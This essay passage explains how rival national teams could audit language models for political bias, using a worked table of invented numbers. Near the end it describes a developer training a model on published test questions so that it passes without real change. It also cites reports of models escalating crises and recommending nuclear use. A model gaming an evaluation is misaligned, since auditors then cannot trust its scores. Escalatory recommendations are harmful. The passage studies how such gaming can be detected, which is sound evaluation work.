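All the numbers in this example are invented. The American and Chinese teams each write 100 questions, 50 about misconduct by the other country's government and 50 mirror questions about their own. Two American models, A and B, and two Chinese models, C and D, answer all 200 questions in English five times. A model shields a government if it refuses to answer, makes a false claim in that government's favour or gives only that government's side. The judges give each model one verdict per question, based on what it does in most of its five attempts.

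Each cell in the table is the number of answers that shield Beijing (out of 50) minus the number that shield Washington (also out of 50). A positive number means a lean towards China.

| Model | American team's questions | Chinese team's questions |
|---|---|---|
| American A | 10 − 8 = +2 | 6 − 19 = −13 |
| American B | 12 − 5 = +7 | 7 − 15 = −8 |
| Chinese C | 30 − 6 = +24 | 20 − 11 = +9 |
| Chinese D | 30 − 4 = +26 | 8 − 16 = −8 |
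| *Average of American models* | +4.5 | −10.5 |
| *Average of Chinese models* | +25 | +0.5 |

Either team could report a striking result using only its own half of the test. All four models lean towards China on the American team's questions, while three of the four, including one of the Chinese models, lean towards the United States on the Chinese team's questions.

Reading across the rows shows the effect of the question writers. Models A, B and C each score 15 points higher on the American team's questions than on the Chinese team's. Two of those models are American, and there is no obvious reason they would favour Beijing only when Americans write the questions, so the shift probably comes from the questions themselves. Each team may have asked about graver or more sensitive events abroad than at home, and models may be more evasive about such events whichever government is involved.

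The models can be compared within a column, where they have all answered the same questions. C is 17 points more favourable to China than B on both the American team's questions and the Chinese team's. That difference doesn't depend on who wrote the questions, so it comes from the models. With 50 questions of each kind, a gap of less than about 12 points between two models could easily be chance, so the 5-point gap between A and B means little.

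Model D's results are harder to interpret. It is 19 points more favourable to China than B on the American team's questions, but the two models have the same score on the Chinese team's. The American team may have asked about subjects that the Chinese team avoided, such as Tiananmen, and D may have restrictions on those subjects. In that case D is biased, and the Chinese team's questions did not reveal it. Or the American team may have used loaded premises that D disputed and the other models accepted.

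The third team can tell these explanations apart by writing its own questions on 20 of the American team's China topics, without seeing the original wording. Suppose D shielded Beijing on 14 of the original 20 questions. If it shields Beijing on 13 of the new ones, the effect comes from the topics, and the auditors can report a bias on those topics. If it shields Beijing on only 4, most of the effect came from the American team's wording.

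On average, the Chinese models are more favourable to China than the American ones by 20.5 points on the American team's questions and by 11 points on the Chinese team's. Both sets of results support the conclusion that these Chinese models lean further towards Beijing. The report should give both gaps, because an audit using only the American team's questions would have reported a gap almost twice as large as one using only the Chinese team's.

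### What could go wrong

Chinese participants may not be free to write what they think. A researcher in Beijing who writes a pointed question about the 1989 crackdown takes a risk that an American who writes one about Guantánamo Bay does not, and the mirror questions would require Chinese participants to take that risk. The third team could write the most dangerous questions instead, or collect them anonymously from Chinese citizens abroad, and label them as its own in the results. Nobody in China should have to approve those questions or sign the findings on them. This arrangement protects people better than it represents their views, because others still couldn't tell whether the Chinese team was silent on a subject because its members had no objection or because they were afraid to raise one. American participants have far more freedom, though a team that depends on federal grants might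 also avoid some subjects.

Governments could use the results as propaganda, with Beijing publicising the right-hand column of the table and Washington the left-hand one. Emphasis can also become one-sided without bad intent. Jensen and Atalan's article opens with the "concerning escalatory tendencies" of Chinese models, DeepSeek in particular. But in the test of conventional crises it describes, Alibaba's Qwen2 escalated almost 45% of the time, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did so about as often, and DeepSeek ranked behind them. The article has stronger evidence against DeepSeek from a separate test involving nuclear weapons, which the model recommended using more than 10% of the time.

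The teams could agree on the format of the main table and opening summary before the results arrive, and always publish the two halves together. A ministry could still quote only one column, but a journalist could then easily spot the omission.

A developer could also train its model on the published questions until it passes them, without changing how the model answers anything else. The usual defence is to keep some questions secret and write new ones for each round. If D's lean fell from +26 to +4 on the old questions but only to +22 on new ones of similar difficulty, its developer probably trained it for the test. The third team can keep questions secret when testing open-weight models, including many of the Chinese ones, by running them on its own computers, but a closed model such as Claude runs on servers where its provider may be able to see the questions. The fairest arrangement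 is to ask each closed model the secret questions only once per round, within a few days, and then treat those questions as public for every developer.

Finally, two rivals can share an assumption that neither notices. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and neither has joined the 2017 treaty that bans them. If all four models dismissed the treaty as unrealistic, neither national team would have much reason to notice, and comparing the models would not reveal it. A team from Mexico, which has joined the treaty, might readily ask about it. The third team should therefore write its own questions, perhaps another 50, about how both powers treat smaller countries. That team will have interests and assumptions too. Changing the third country in each round would expose more of what the first two take for granted, but no number of teams can prove that every shared assumption has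 been found.
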